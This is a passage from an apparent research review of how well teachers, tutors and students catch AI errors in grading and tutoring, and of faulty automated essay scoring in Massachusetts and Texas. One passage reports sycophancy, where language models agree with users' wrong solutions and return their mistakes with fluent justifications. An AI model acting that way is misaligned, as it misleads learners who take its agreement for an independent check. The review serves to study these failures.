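Lu and colleagues did collect some evidence about p. To test the scoring procedure, they had an expert mark 60 essays by hand, which took more than 13 hours and produced 2,100 judgements. GPT-4o's matched 84.6% of them. If the expert was always right and the 60 essays were typical, the AI was wrong about 15.4% of the time. The assistants changed only 11.3% of its judgements, so on those assumptions they missed at least a quarter of its errors, as in the second row of the table. If some of their changes were mistaken, they missed more.

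This estimate is rough because it relies on a single expert, who may also have made mistakes. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often than GPT-4o did, so some of the disagreement may come from criteria that reasonable people read differently.

Assistants also reversed fewer judgements on the second assignment, with fewer than one per essay compared with more than four on the first. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, which made the AI more accurate. It can't be due to the same people growing complacent, because the assistants who had the AI's help on the second assignment had worked without it on the first. They may have been a less critical group, though. The expert's 84.6% covers both assignments together, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

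Whatever errors the assistants missed in the AI's judgements, their finished comments to students were rated at least as accurate as comments written without AI. Lu and colleagues used another language model to rate the comments, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of two researchers. It rated 97.6% of the comments written with AI suggestions as accurate, compared with 96.0% of those that assistants wrote alone.

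### Faster marking in Brussels

AI marking did save graders time in a trial at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 mark students' handwritten answers to short mathematics tests. It marked each answer five times, and the software proposed the highest mark, which a person then had to accept or change. In a timed comparison, six experienced graders worked 23% faster with the AI's marks and reasons than without them. The true saving could be from 1% to 41%, and the article's introduction gives it as 16%.

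A grader who reads less carefully also finishes sooner, so the value of the time saved depends on how many errors she misses. The trial had no reference marks, so it couldn't measure missed errors and only compared the graders with each other and with the AI. Without the AI's marks, two graders typically differed by one point out of ten, and each differed from the AI by about as much. When they could see its marks, the typical difference shrank but the average difference hardly changed, because the graders still disagreed strongly with the AI on a few answers. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with anchoring.

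In about 3% of the comparisons, graders disagreed with the AI by more than any two graders disagreed with each other. They were evidently willing to overrule it when a mark looked badly wrong, though it is unknown how many bad marks they accepted. The team had hoped to draw attention to doubtful answers by flagging those where the AI's five marks varied most, but they found no threshold that separated real errors from harmless variation.

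Some of the graders' disagreements with the AI came from a fault in the marking key, not from the AI's mistakes. On one question, both graders looked for a step that the key didn't mention, and agreement with the AI fell. The AI had apparently followed the key as written. The graders' changes would still look like corrections of the AI in a log.

Proposing the highest of five marks protects students from an unlucky low one, but it also means that most of the errors left for the graders to find are marks that are too high. The Greek teachers corrected errors of this kind less fully.

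Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, compared AI marks for 70 handwritten exams with marks that instructors had given independently, so the instructors could not have been anchored by the AI. Like the Cambridge team, they suggest using the AI as a "second grader". Nobody in the study reviewed the AI's marks, so it doesn't show whether people catch the AI's errors.

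### Distrust in Washington

In the Washington pilot, distrust of the AI's scores gave teachers a reason to check them. Tian and colleagues found that 42% of the teachers who returned the survey did not think the AI's feedback was useful. Teachers described it as a "first draft". An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant, whose quick first pass a teacher still had to review before deciding the final grade. Some of an English teacher's students also asked whether a low score was accurate, because the comments beside it were so positive.

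Such mismatches are useful clues because they are visible in a single piece of work. But the logs recorded how much work the AI scored and whether teachers returned feedback, not how many scores were wrong or how many errors teachers corrected. The pilot also lasted only seven weeks, and the teachers met weekly to discuss the software, which may have kept them alert.

The Greek experiment also suggests that people who distrust AI do not necessarily check it carefully. Its teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade and doubtful that it was ethical, but they corrected harsh marks less when those marks came from an AI. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew could be wrong.

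### Human tutors who approved an AI tutor's messages

A reviewer can also check an AI tutor's messages before the student sees them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google language model adapted for teaching. When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform opened a chat. In some chats, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the rest, LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

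Students did about as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. After chatting with LearnLM, 66.2% of students answered the first question of the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% after chatting with a tutor. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.4 points in the tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. No group used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' review contributed.

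The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The report says that a review of the drafts found no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of the total. But the reviewers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Nobody checked the other 2,691 after they went to students, so the count includes only errors that tutors caught. The tutors could have missed none or several dozen.

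The five cases show that tutors read at least some drafts closely. In one, LearnLM asked about "three numbers" when there were two, and in another it misquoted the answer the student had chosen. A tutor had to compare the draft with the question or the conversation to notice these mistakes. But most edits had other purposes. The most common was to change the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had found the answer, and about a fifth changed the tone. Such edits lower the approval rate without correcting an error, so a low approval rate doesn't prove that tutors are vigilant either.

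A modest check of the approved drafts would not have shown how reliably the tutors caught errors. If experts had read 300 of the drafts at random and found no errors, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as 1%, or about 27 errors among the 2,691. The tutors would then have caught 5 of 32 errors. When errors are this rare, researchers need either a very large sample or errors planted on purpose.

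LearnLM's errors were probably rare because Eedi gave it the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the correct one and the likely misconception. A chatbot that a student uses at home usually has none of this information. Fewer errors are better for students, but the remaining ones may be harder for tutors to notice, as rare items were for people searching pictures.

The tutors' workload could make this worse. In the gauge experiment, people became complacent only when they had other tasks. In the LearnLM trial, 82% of tutors said the system's most useful feature was helping them support several students at once, and an informal test afterward suggested that they could handle more conversations with LearnLM than without it. A service that wanted to save money by giving each tutor more conversations would also need to know how many errors tutors miss at the higher load.

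### Which studies measured errors independently

Only the Greek experiment compared reviewers' decisions with errors that the researchers had identified in advance.

| Study | What the reviewers did | How the researchers identified errors |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Changed or kept one wrong mark | They set the wrong mark themselves |
| Lu and colleagues | Approved or changed judgements on 703 essays | An expert marked 60 essays, which tested the AI and not the assistants |
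| Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | Accepted or changed every proposed mark | They had no reference marks, only marks from graders working without the AI |
| Tian and colleagues | Reviewed AI scores and comments | They relied on what teachers reported |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | Approved, edited or replaced 3,617 messages | Reviewers looked only at the messages that tutors had changed |

The Greek experiment is strong evidence about a narrow question. It shows that many teachers do not fully correct a wrong mark even when the correct one is easy to work out, and that attributing a harsh mark to an AI makes this slightly worse. The other studies show that trained people change a fair amount of AI output and sometimes catch small mistakes. None of them reports a detection rate for teachers or tutors in their ordinary work.

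Lu and colleagues may already have the data to calculate one. About half of the essays in their trial went through FeedbackWriter, so if the expert's 60 essays were a fair sample, roughly 30 of them also have a record of what an assistant did with each of the AI's judgements. At the error rate the expert found, those 30 essays would contain about 160 wrong judgements. Comparing the expert's findings with the assistants' records would show how many of these the assistants corrected, and how many correct judgements they changed.

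## Whether learners notice when an AI tutor is wrong

The teachers and tutors in those trials already knew the subject, but a learner expected to catch an AI tutor's mistakes usually has to check material she hasn't learned yet. She can sometimes substitute a solution back into an equation or notice that the tutor has contradicted itself, but these checks work better for a wrong number than for a wrong explanation.

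Learners can rely too much on an AI tutor in two ways. Suppose a student asks one to differentiate x² sin x. If it answers 2x cos x and she writes that down, she has accepted a wrong answer. If it correctly answers 2x sin x + x² cos x and she copies that without learning the product rule, her homework contains no mistake to catch, and the gap in her knowledge appears only when she takes a test without the tutor. The second case doesn't strictly fit the definition of over-reliance, which requires a wrong output, but it comes from the same habit of using the tutor instead of thinking.

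### How often a tutor's feedback is wrong

In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam on a platform that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. The platform sent the model each question, the lecturers' correct answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. Even so, *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports errors in 167 of the 2,389 feedback messages, or 7%. This broad count included anything that might mislead a first-term student.

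Of the faulty messages, 137 were about wrong answers and 30 were about correct ones. Students got about half the exercises wrong, so 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with about 3% of comments on correct answers. Faulty comments were therefore more common when students most needed an explanation.

Some errors were easy to spot. Ten students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 told them the right answer was 30 cents. Other errors were much harder to spot. In 30 messages, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household had children) as the number of children, which a student new to regression could easily accept as correct. Herklotz and colleagues didn't measure how many errors students noticed, but 93% of the participants who answered a later survey rated the comments as useful.

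A learner can also cause the tutor's error. Language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes carried over into the AI's advice and worsened both the advice and the users' final work. A student who asks a tutor whether her faulty solution is right may therefore get her mistake back with a fluent justification, which she could easily take for an independent opinion. Training people to write better prompts reduced how often the AI copied their mistakes outright, but it didn't stop mistakes from carrying over.

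### How often learners accept a wrong answer

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles meant for grades 7 and 8 (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and the researchers had picked wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first. Students who rejected GPT-4o's answer then chose from four other options.

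| What the students did | When GPT-4o was right | When GPT-4o was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Used its answer | 103 (72%) | 75 (52%) |
| Rejected it and chose the right answer | Not possible | 22 (15%) |
| Rejected it and chose a wrong answer | 41 (28%) | 47 (33%) |

Students accepted about half of the wrong answers, and 34 of the 36 accepted at least one. Students who rejected a wrong answer hadn't necessarily found the mistake. Only 22 of the 69 rejections (32%) led to the right answer, and guessing would have produced about 25%. On two of the puzzles, only 3 of the 35 students who rejected GPT-4o's answer found the right one.

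Overall, the students answered 43% of the puzzles correctly, but they would have scored 50% by accepting every answer. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because a student who rejected a correct answer could not go back to it. In ordinary homework, she might work the problem out and reach the same answer.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) let students talk to the AI instead of judging screenshots. The study recruited 318 university students to learn either Python programming or game theory in one session of about 100 minutes. Two thirds, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed. Everyone then took an exam without it.

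In Python, GPT-4o made almost no errors for students to catch. In game theory, it did well on easy problems, much worse on medium ones, and somewhat better on hard ones than on medium ones. When it was wrong, students corrected it most often on easy problems and rarely on medium or hard ones. Even on easy problems, most corrections matched a correct answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students seldom found the error on their own, and almost never did on hard problems.

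Of the 125 game theory students who used GPT-4o for the assignment, Yi and colleagues classed 24 as error-correctors, meaning they replaced a wrong answer from the AI with a right one. Others made their work worse by following its suggestions, including one student who changed a right answer after GPT-4o suggested a wrong one.

The conditions discouraged checking. Students had 20 minutes for four problems, and the bonus payments rewarded speed as well as accuracy. About a third of them asked GPT-4o for an answer before seriously attempting the first game theory problem, and more than 80% did so on the last. They may have been running out of time, or the later problems may have been too hard to attempt.

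*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT during quizzes, reached a more favourable conclusion, that the students were thinking critically and did not over-rely on the AI. In 315 attempts, they ignored correct advice and answered wrongly 46 times, but followed wrong advice only 13 times. However, the second number may be low only because ChatGPT was rarely wrong. Students overrode its wrong advice and got the right answer in 9 attempts. Excluding anyone who rejected wrong advice and still answered wrongly, students followed wrong advice in 13 of 22 cases, or 59%. On the same basis, the Estonian students followed it in 75 of 97 cases, or 77%.

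### Whether a lesson about AI helps

Puppart and Aru also tested a remedy. Before the puzzles, 19 of their students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

The students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The text had a clearer effect on correct answers. Its readers rejected 37% of them, compared with 19% in the other group.

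The sensitivity measure used earlier to compare two teachers is about 0.37 for the students who read the longer text and 0.73 for the others. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of all answers, right or wrong. There is no sign that it made them better at telling the two apart, though the groups are too small to show that it made them worse.

A longer lesson had better results with younger students. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had 116 French students aged 13 to 15 solve six science problems with a chatbot, which for most of them was GPT-4o mini. Two days earlier, 76 of the students had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and revising their prompts. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

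Workshop students accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final answers were slightly better. They accepted good prompts about as often as the other students, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made them suspicious of prompts in general.

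This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 students who attended it missed the test. The problems also differed from the Estonian puzzles. A student can see that an answer is too vague or doesn't fit the exercise by comparing it with the sheet in front of her, but to find a mistake in a chain of reasoning, she has to be able to follow the reasoning. Two hours of teaching may help with the first task without helping much with the second.

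### Right answers and worse exams

The best-known evidence on the second failure comes from a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly a thousand students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024, published in a journal in 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. It covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

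One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). A third group had only their textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the practice results.

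| Group | Practice grades, compared with the textbook group | Exam grades, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both tutors were working very well. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own.

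The trial's results probably reflect both failures. Students did far better in practice with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, although GPT Tutor withheld the answers. That would be strange if GPT Base had always given correct answers, because students could have copied them. In Munich a few months later, GPT-4 made mistakes even when it was given the correct solutions. Some of the Turkish students may have lost marks because they learned something false.

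The Python course is a cleaner test because GPT-4o was almost always right there. Yi and colleagues classed 28 of the 54 students with access to it as relying on it for final answers without first trying most of the problems. These students did much better on the assignment than students without AI, but had no clear advantage on the exam, which followed a 20-minute review. They chose to work this way, though, so they may have been weaker or less motivated from the start.

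*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a similar result outside school. People were better at judging whether information was true while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without it declined over the four-week study. The researchers suspected short-term dependence on the AI, but could not rule out tiredness.

### Tutors that make the learner do the work

GPT Tutor avoided the damage, but its students learned no more than those who had textbooks. A two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, suggests one reason such tutors add so little. Oreopoulos and Low ran the trial in 18 middle schools, where students could use Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises the results.

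Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but most soon made little use of it. The median student sent it a message on a third of practice days and used it in only 17% of sessions where they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many others were one or two words long, or were clicks on a suggested prompt.

Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI have produced a gain of about 0.10 at the same level of use. Human tutoring produces an average gain of 0.32 across 36 studies, which would move the same student to about the 63rd percentile. Khanmigo's students mostly didn't ask it for help, so they didn't over-rely on it.

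In a November 2026 paper, Asher and colleagues asked whether a tutor helps students more if it doesn't wait for them to ask. Their experiment included 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for the length of fence around a field. Each participant practised on three such problems and, after each attempt, got one of four types of feedback: the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, the same explanation plus a comment from Gemini 3.5 Flash on the participant's mistake, or a conversation with Gemini.

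Gemini asked questions that led towards the answer, and revealed it only if the participant had not found it after six replies. One participant left a whole side of a rectangular yard out of her equation because that side had a ten-foot gate. Gemini asked her first about a yard with no gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side, and she reached the correct equation herself. Participants in this group made 206 mistakes and resolved 131 (64%) during the conversations.

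On harder versions of the practice problems, the conversation group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that read explanations, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted no gain. They had also expected the conversations to feel more burdensome, but participants found them less frustrating and more interesting. The comments on individual mistakes had no measurable benefit over the standard explanation.

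This is a promising result for a design that largely prevents the second failure, because learners have to try before they get help and can't get the answer just by asking. But the evidence for the gain is thin. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to nearly half a standard deviation, and it didn't extend to two questions that went beyond the practised skills. Participants took the test right after practising, so nobody knows whether the gain would last. The conversations also took 13 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other types of feedback, and six more minutes of ordinary practice might have helped too.

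The experiment provides less evidence about the first failure. Like LearnLM in the British trial, Gemini had the correct answer to every problem, so it probably made few errors. Nobody reviewed its messages before participants read them. But the researchers have published the transcripts, so someone could count how often Gemini misled learners and how often they noticed.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 trial with 274 participants. People who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no hints. Learning gains from ChatGPT's hints did not differ significantly from gains from hints written by human tutors.

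By default, language models may not challenge learners much. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared responses to the same student mistakes from human tutors and seven models, including GPT-4. The larger models came close to expert tutors in rated quality, but the models generally did less to make students justify their reasoning or reconsider their answers. A student who has to justify a step may discover that it is wrong, whether the step was hers or the tutor's.

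### Which learners catch more

Learners who know more are better able to use an AI tutor critically. Yi and colleagues sorted students into three levels using a short test of the mathematics or programming they would need. In game theory, the share of students who tried problems first, checked GPT-4o's answers or corrected them was 16 percentage points higher with each step up in level. It was higher by a similar amount with each step up in the ranking of their university. A school that relies on learners to catch a tutor's errors therefore gives the least protection to students with the weakest background knowledge.

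The students who worked this way also did better on the exam, possibly because finding a tutor's mistakes teaches the subject. To show that an answer is wrong, a student has to work out why, which is good practice. Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students who confidently notice an error could learn from the extra time they spend on the question.

Students who can find errors probably knew more to begin with. When Yi and colleagues accounted for behaviour, the exam advantage of better-prepared students shrank by about 32% in Python but only 19% in game theory, where there were real errors to catch. Critical habits may matter, but most of the advantage seems to come from something else. To find out whether looking for errors helps students learn, researchers would have to give some learners a tutor that makes mistakes and others an accurate one, then test both groups.

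### Whether rarer errors are harder to spot

AI tutors make fewer mistakes than they did when most of these trials took place. Yi and colleagues gave their assignment problems to ten models released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and February 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Nearly all the models could solve the Python and easy game theory problems. Newer models were clearly more accurate on the medium and hard game theory problems, but still made some mistakes.

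The mistakes that remain are therefore mostly on harder problems, where students rarely corrected GPT-4o. This is one reason to expect learners to spot a smaller share of them. Another is that people tend to miss rare things. Learners may also look less carefully. After one session, students who had used GPT-4o were less worried about inaccurate AI answers than those who had not.

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. For example, an older tutor might make 70 errors in 1,000 messages, 40 of them obvious and 30 convincing. A learner who spots 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the convincing ones would catch 35 of the 70. A newer tutor might make only 5 obvious errors and 20 convincing ones in the same number of messages, and at the same rates she would catch 6 of the 25. Her detection rate would fall from 50% to 24%, but she would be better off with the newer tutor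 because she would miss 19 errors instead of 35.

Frequent errors don't make people alert either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment in which people could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Only 9% of their answers were correct, compared with 27% among people without AI. They admitted not knowing the answer 3% of the time, compared with 44% among people without AI. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy only to 16% and admissions of not knowing only to 8%. The participants were not students in a course, but a learner who no longer notices that she doesn't know something has little reason to check what a tutor tells her.

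More accurate tutors do not solve the second failure. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5. A student who copies every answer gets better homework marks with a more accurate tutor but has even less reason to work anything out herself.

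## Errors that appear only in aggregate or months later

An accurate grader still makes many mistakes when it marks hundreds of thousands of essays, but most teachers see few or none of them. In Massachusetts and Texas, officials corrected many essay scores only after schools had compared students' work with the scores it received. AI graders can also shift almost every mark by a few points, and nobody can recognise that fault from a single essay.

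### The faulty scores in Massachusetts

In mid-July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some state test scores did not fit the essays. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, thought two of the scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. A third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

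The district told the state education department, and the department's contractor, Cognia, investigated. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had the wrong score. The department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it had resolved the problem by early August. Families usually receive full reports in the autumn, so the correction probably came before most of them saw a score.

The department sends preliminary results to schools so that schools can report problems like this one. But few teachers had anything to report, because only about one essay in 540 had a faulty score. If the faults had fallen at random and each student had written two essays, about nine in ten classes of 25 would have had none. The three Lowell essays suggest that the faults clustered, in which case even more classes would have had none.

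The state average would not have revealed the problem either. The scores on the three Lowell essays were too low by an average of three points. If every faulty score was off by that much, the state average fell by less than 0.006 of a point. But anyone who read the third essay alongside its score could see that 0 was wrong.

### How many students each district had

The department told Boston.com that the fault affected "an average of one or two students' scores" in each of 145 districts. That doesn't fit its other figures, because 1,400 essays over 145 districts is almost ten per district.

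Some students may have had two faulty scores, but that explains only part of the gap. Massachusetts shares test questions with Rhode Island, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* lists at most two computer-scored essay questions for any grade from 3 to 8. The 1,400 essays therefore came from at least roughly 700 students, or about five per district.

The mean is almost ten faulty essays per district, though "one or two" could still be right for a typical district. If 100 of the districts had one or two each, or 150 in total, the other 45 would have had 1,250, or about 28 each. The department may have reported a median and called it an average, or it may have made a mistake.

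### Why the 10% check may have missed them

If people had re-read a random 10% of the essays, they would have read about 140 of the faulty ones. Massachusetts DESE calls its 10% check in grades 3 to 8 a "read-behind" of the computer's first score. A spokesperson told Boston.com that the check lets the department compare the two scores and look for discrepancies.

Rhode Island's report describes a different use of the 10%. Measurement Incorporated scored both states' answers in a single pool. Its engine gave each essay a score and a confidence level for that score. The engine's score stood for the 90% of essays with the highest confidence. The other 10%, mostly essays on the line between two scores, went to expert scorers, whose scores became the official ones.

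According to a footnote in the report, this procedure produced no pairs of human and machine scores for the same essay. The contractor therefore couldn't calculate how often human scores matched the engine's that year. If Massachusetts essays followed the same route, people were scoring the hardest essays, not checking the engine's scores. An essay that the engine scored 0 with high confidence would never have reached them.

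This would explain why a teacher found the fault before the scorers did, but it conflicts with the department's account. It is an inference from the shared scoring pool, and neither state has confirmed it for Massachusetts.

A genuine random check could also have missed the pattern. It would have produced about 75,000 second readings, and scorers often disagree. On short reading answers in grades 3 and 4, worth up to three points, two human scorers differed by at least two points on 3% and 6% of answers. At those rates, the second readings would show 2,400 to 4,400 such gaps in an ordinary year. An extra 140 would be easy to overlook unless someone looked specifically for the largest gaps.

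The contractor had tested the engine before using it, comparing its scores with human scores on about 300 essays per question. The engine agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with each other. A test like that can show that the engine has learned to score, but it can't detect a technical fault that develops later.

### Rescore requests in Texas

Texas began using computers to score written answers on its state tests, called STAAR, in December 2023. Computers now score about three quarters of the answers, and people score the rest. Districts and parents can ask for a rescore, which a person always does. A Texas Tribune article carried by the San Antonio television station KSAT reports the numbers of rescore requests for reading tests up to 2026. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports how many scores had changed by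 July 2025.

| Spring tests | Requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 (28%), with some requests still open |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 (about 21%, if all came from requests) |

Requests rose more than twentyfold in two years, but errors may not have. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to media coverage and to superintendents telling each other about the process. Rachel White, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, thinks the increase shows that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores.

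The Texas Education Agency points out that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests. This figure includes only the errors the state found and corrected. It is not the error rate, because nobody read most of the answers a second time.

A district pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't change and nothing for a test whose score does. If it expects a share q of its requests to succeed, and a higher score is worth V dollars to it, a request is worthwhile when

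q × V > (1 − q) × 50

For rescoring to break even, a higher score has to be worth about $190 to a district at a success rate of 21%, or about $97 at the 34% that Dallas achieved in 2026. Districts have good reason to value a higher score more than that, because the state grades schools from A to F partly on these tests. Dallas officials estimated that rescoring helped five of their schools earn a better grade in 2026.

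Families may weigh the $50 risk differently. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would take it. His district submitted 59 of the school's tests for rescoring in 2025, and 22 scores rose. Seven students who thought they had failed English had passed.

Those students heard the news weeks after the school year ended. Some no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. If the district had not asked, they would have spent the next year in the wrong classes, and their original scores would have seemed to justify it.

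In 2026, the state also began automatically rescoring some essays, at no charge, when a student's test score was one point below the next performance level. One district responded by submitting essays for rescoring from students who were two points below. This helps the students whose results are most likely to change but makes the statistics harder to interpret.

### Why the corrections don't show who scores better

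Computers had given 58% of the scores that Texas raised in 2026, and people had given 42%. At first sight, this counts against the computers. But computers score three times as many answers as people do. Relative to the number of answers each scored, corrections were more common for people by a factor of

(0.42 ÷ 0.25) / (0.58 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.2

It would be just as wrong to conclude that people score worse, because the answers they score are not typical. According to the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, people score answers that the engine is unsure about or flags as unusual, along with a random sample. Two careful readers are more likely to disagree about a difficult answer, whether a person or the engine scored it first.

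Districts also choose which tests to submit. The agency told one superintendent that districts typically send tests with a reasonable chance of a higher score. Northside, a large San Antonio district, told KSAT that it used its own modelling to pick a school and submitted 60 tests, three of which reached a higher performance level. Nearby Somerset submitted four tests, and three scores rose. North East, another San Antonio district, reviewed its scores and submitted none. Northside's 5% success rate and Somerset's 75% depend on how each district chose its tests and what it counted as success, so they can't be compared as measures of scoring accuracy.

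The state also never lowers a score after a rescore. Suppose two equally good scorers agree on 60% of essays, and the second gives a higher score on 20% and a lower score on 20%. If the state sends a random batch to the second scorer, it will raise 20% of the scores and leave the rest alone. This will make the first scorer look too harsh, even though both were equally generous. Texas raised a similar share in 2026, about 21%, but districts didn't choose tests at random, so the similarity doesn't show that the original scores were fair.

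School districts sued the state over computer scoring, and a court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a person agreed with the computer, but not necessarily which of them was right. To find out which was right, the state would need reference marks for a random sample of answers, including some that people had scored first.

In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores rose. Nearly 40% of them went up by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted came back higher. A district that submits only essays it considers underscored can expect a high success rate, but so many large changes are poorly explained by ordinary disagreement and suggest that something may have gone wrong with third-grade scoring. The pattern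 became visible when districts grouped their results by grade. Neither a single puzzling score nor the statewide average would have revealed it.

Grouped results can also mislead. Many students received zeros for their writing in the first round of computer scoring, and critics blamed the engine. The agency replied that many of those students were retaking the test. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, testified that achievement had declined. More zeros could come from a harsher grader, weaker writing or both. Scorers could separate these causes by re-marking random samples of essays from before and after the change without knowing which year each came from.

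The Texas program is a scoring engine fitted to human marks, so its figures are poor evidence about language models like ChatGPT. Texas officials stress a weaker distinction, that the engine is not generative AI because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. Companies normally fix a language model's parameters before the public uses it, so this does not clearly separate the two. Two British studies have tested language models on university essays.

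### Marks pulled towards the middle

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* gives the full results of the Cambridge-led project. The team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three universities had submitted for their degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, using a fifth of the essays to pick the best prompt. They combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

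| University | Essays | Same degree band as the human mark | Average gap between AI and human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

The report's summary gives the range of agreement as 35% to 65%, but the highest figure for the combined marks is 63%, which the project's ai@cam page also gives. Average agreement, weighted by the number of essays, was about 44%.

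On average, every model marked several points lower than the human markers on essays that humans gave 75, and several points higher on essays that humans gave 50. The models and the human markers agreed on average at marks from the upper 50s to the low 60s, near the centre of each university's marks. Some prompts warned the models about this tendency, but it persisted.

The usual software checks would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time. The three models' marks also agreed closely with one another, so checking one model's marks against another's would have been falsely reassuring.

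In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at Cardiff University. They had two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant) mark 50 first-year bioscience essays using a seven-criterion rubric. The average human mark was 66.1. Depending on the model and the prompt, the average AI mark ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher.

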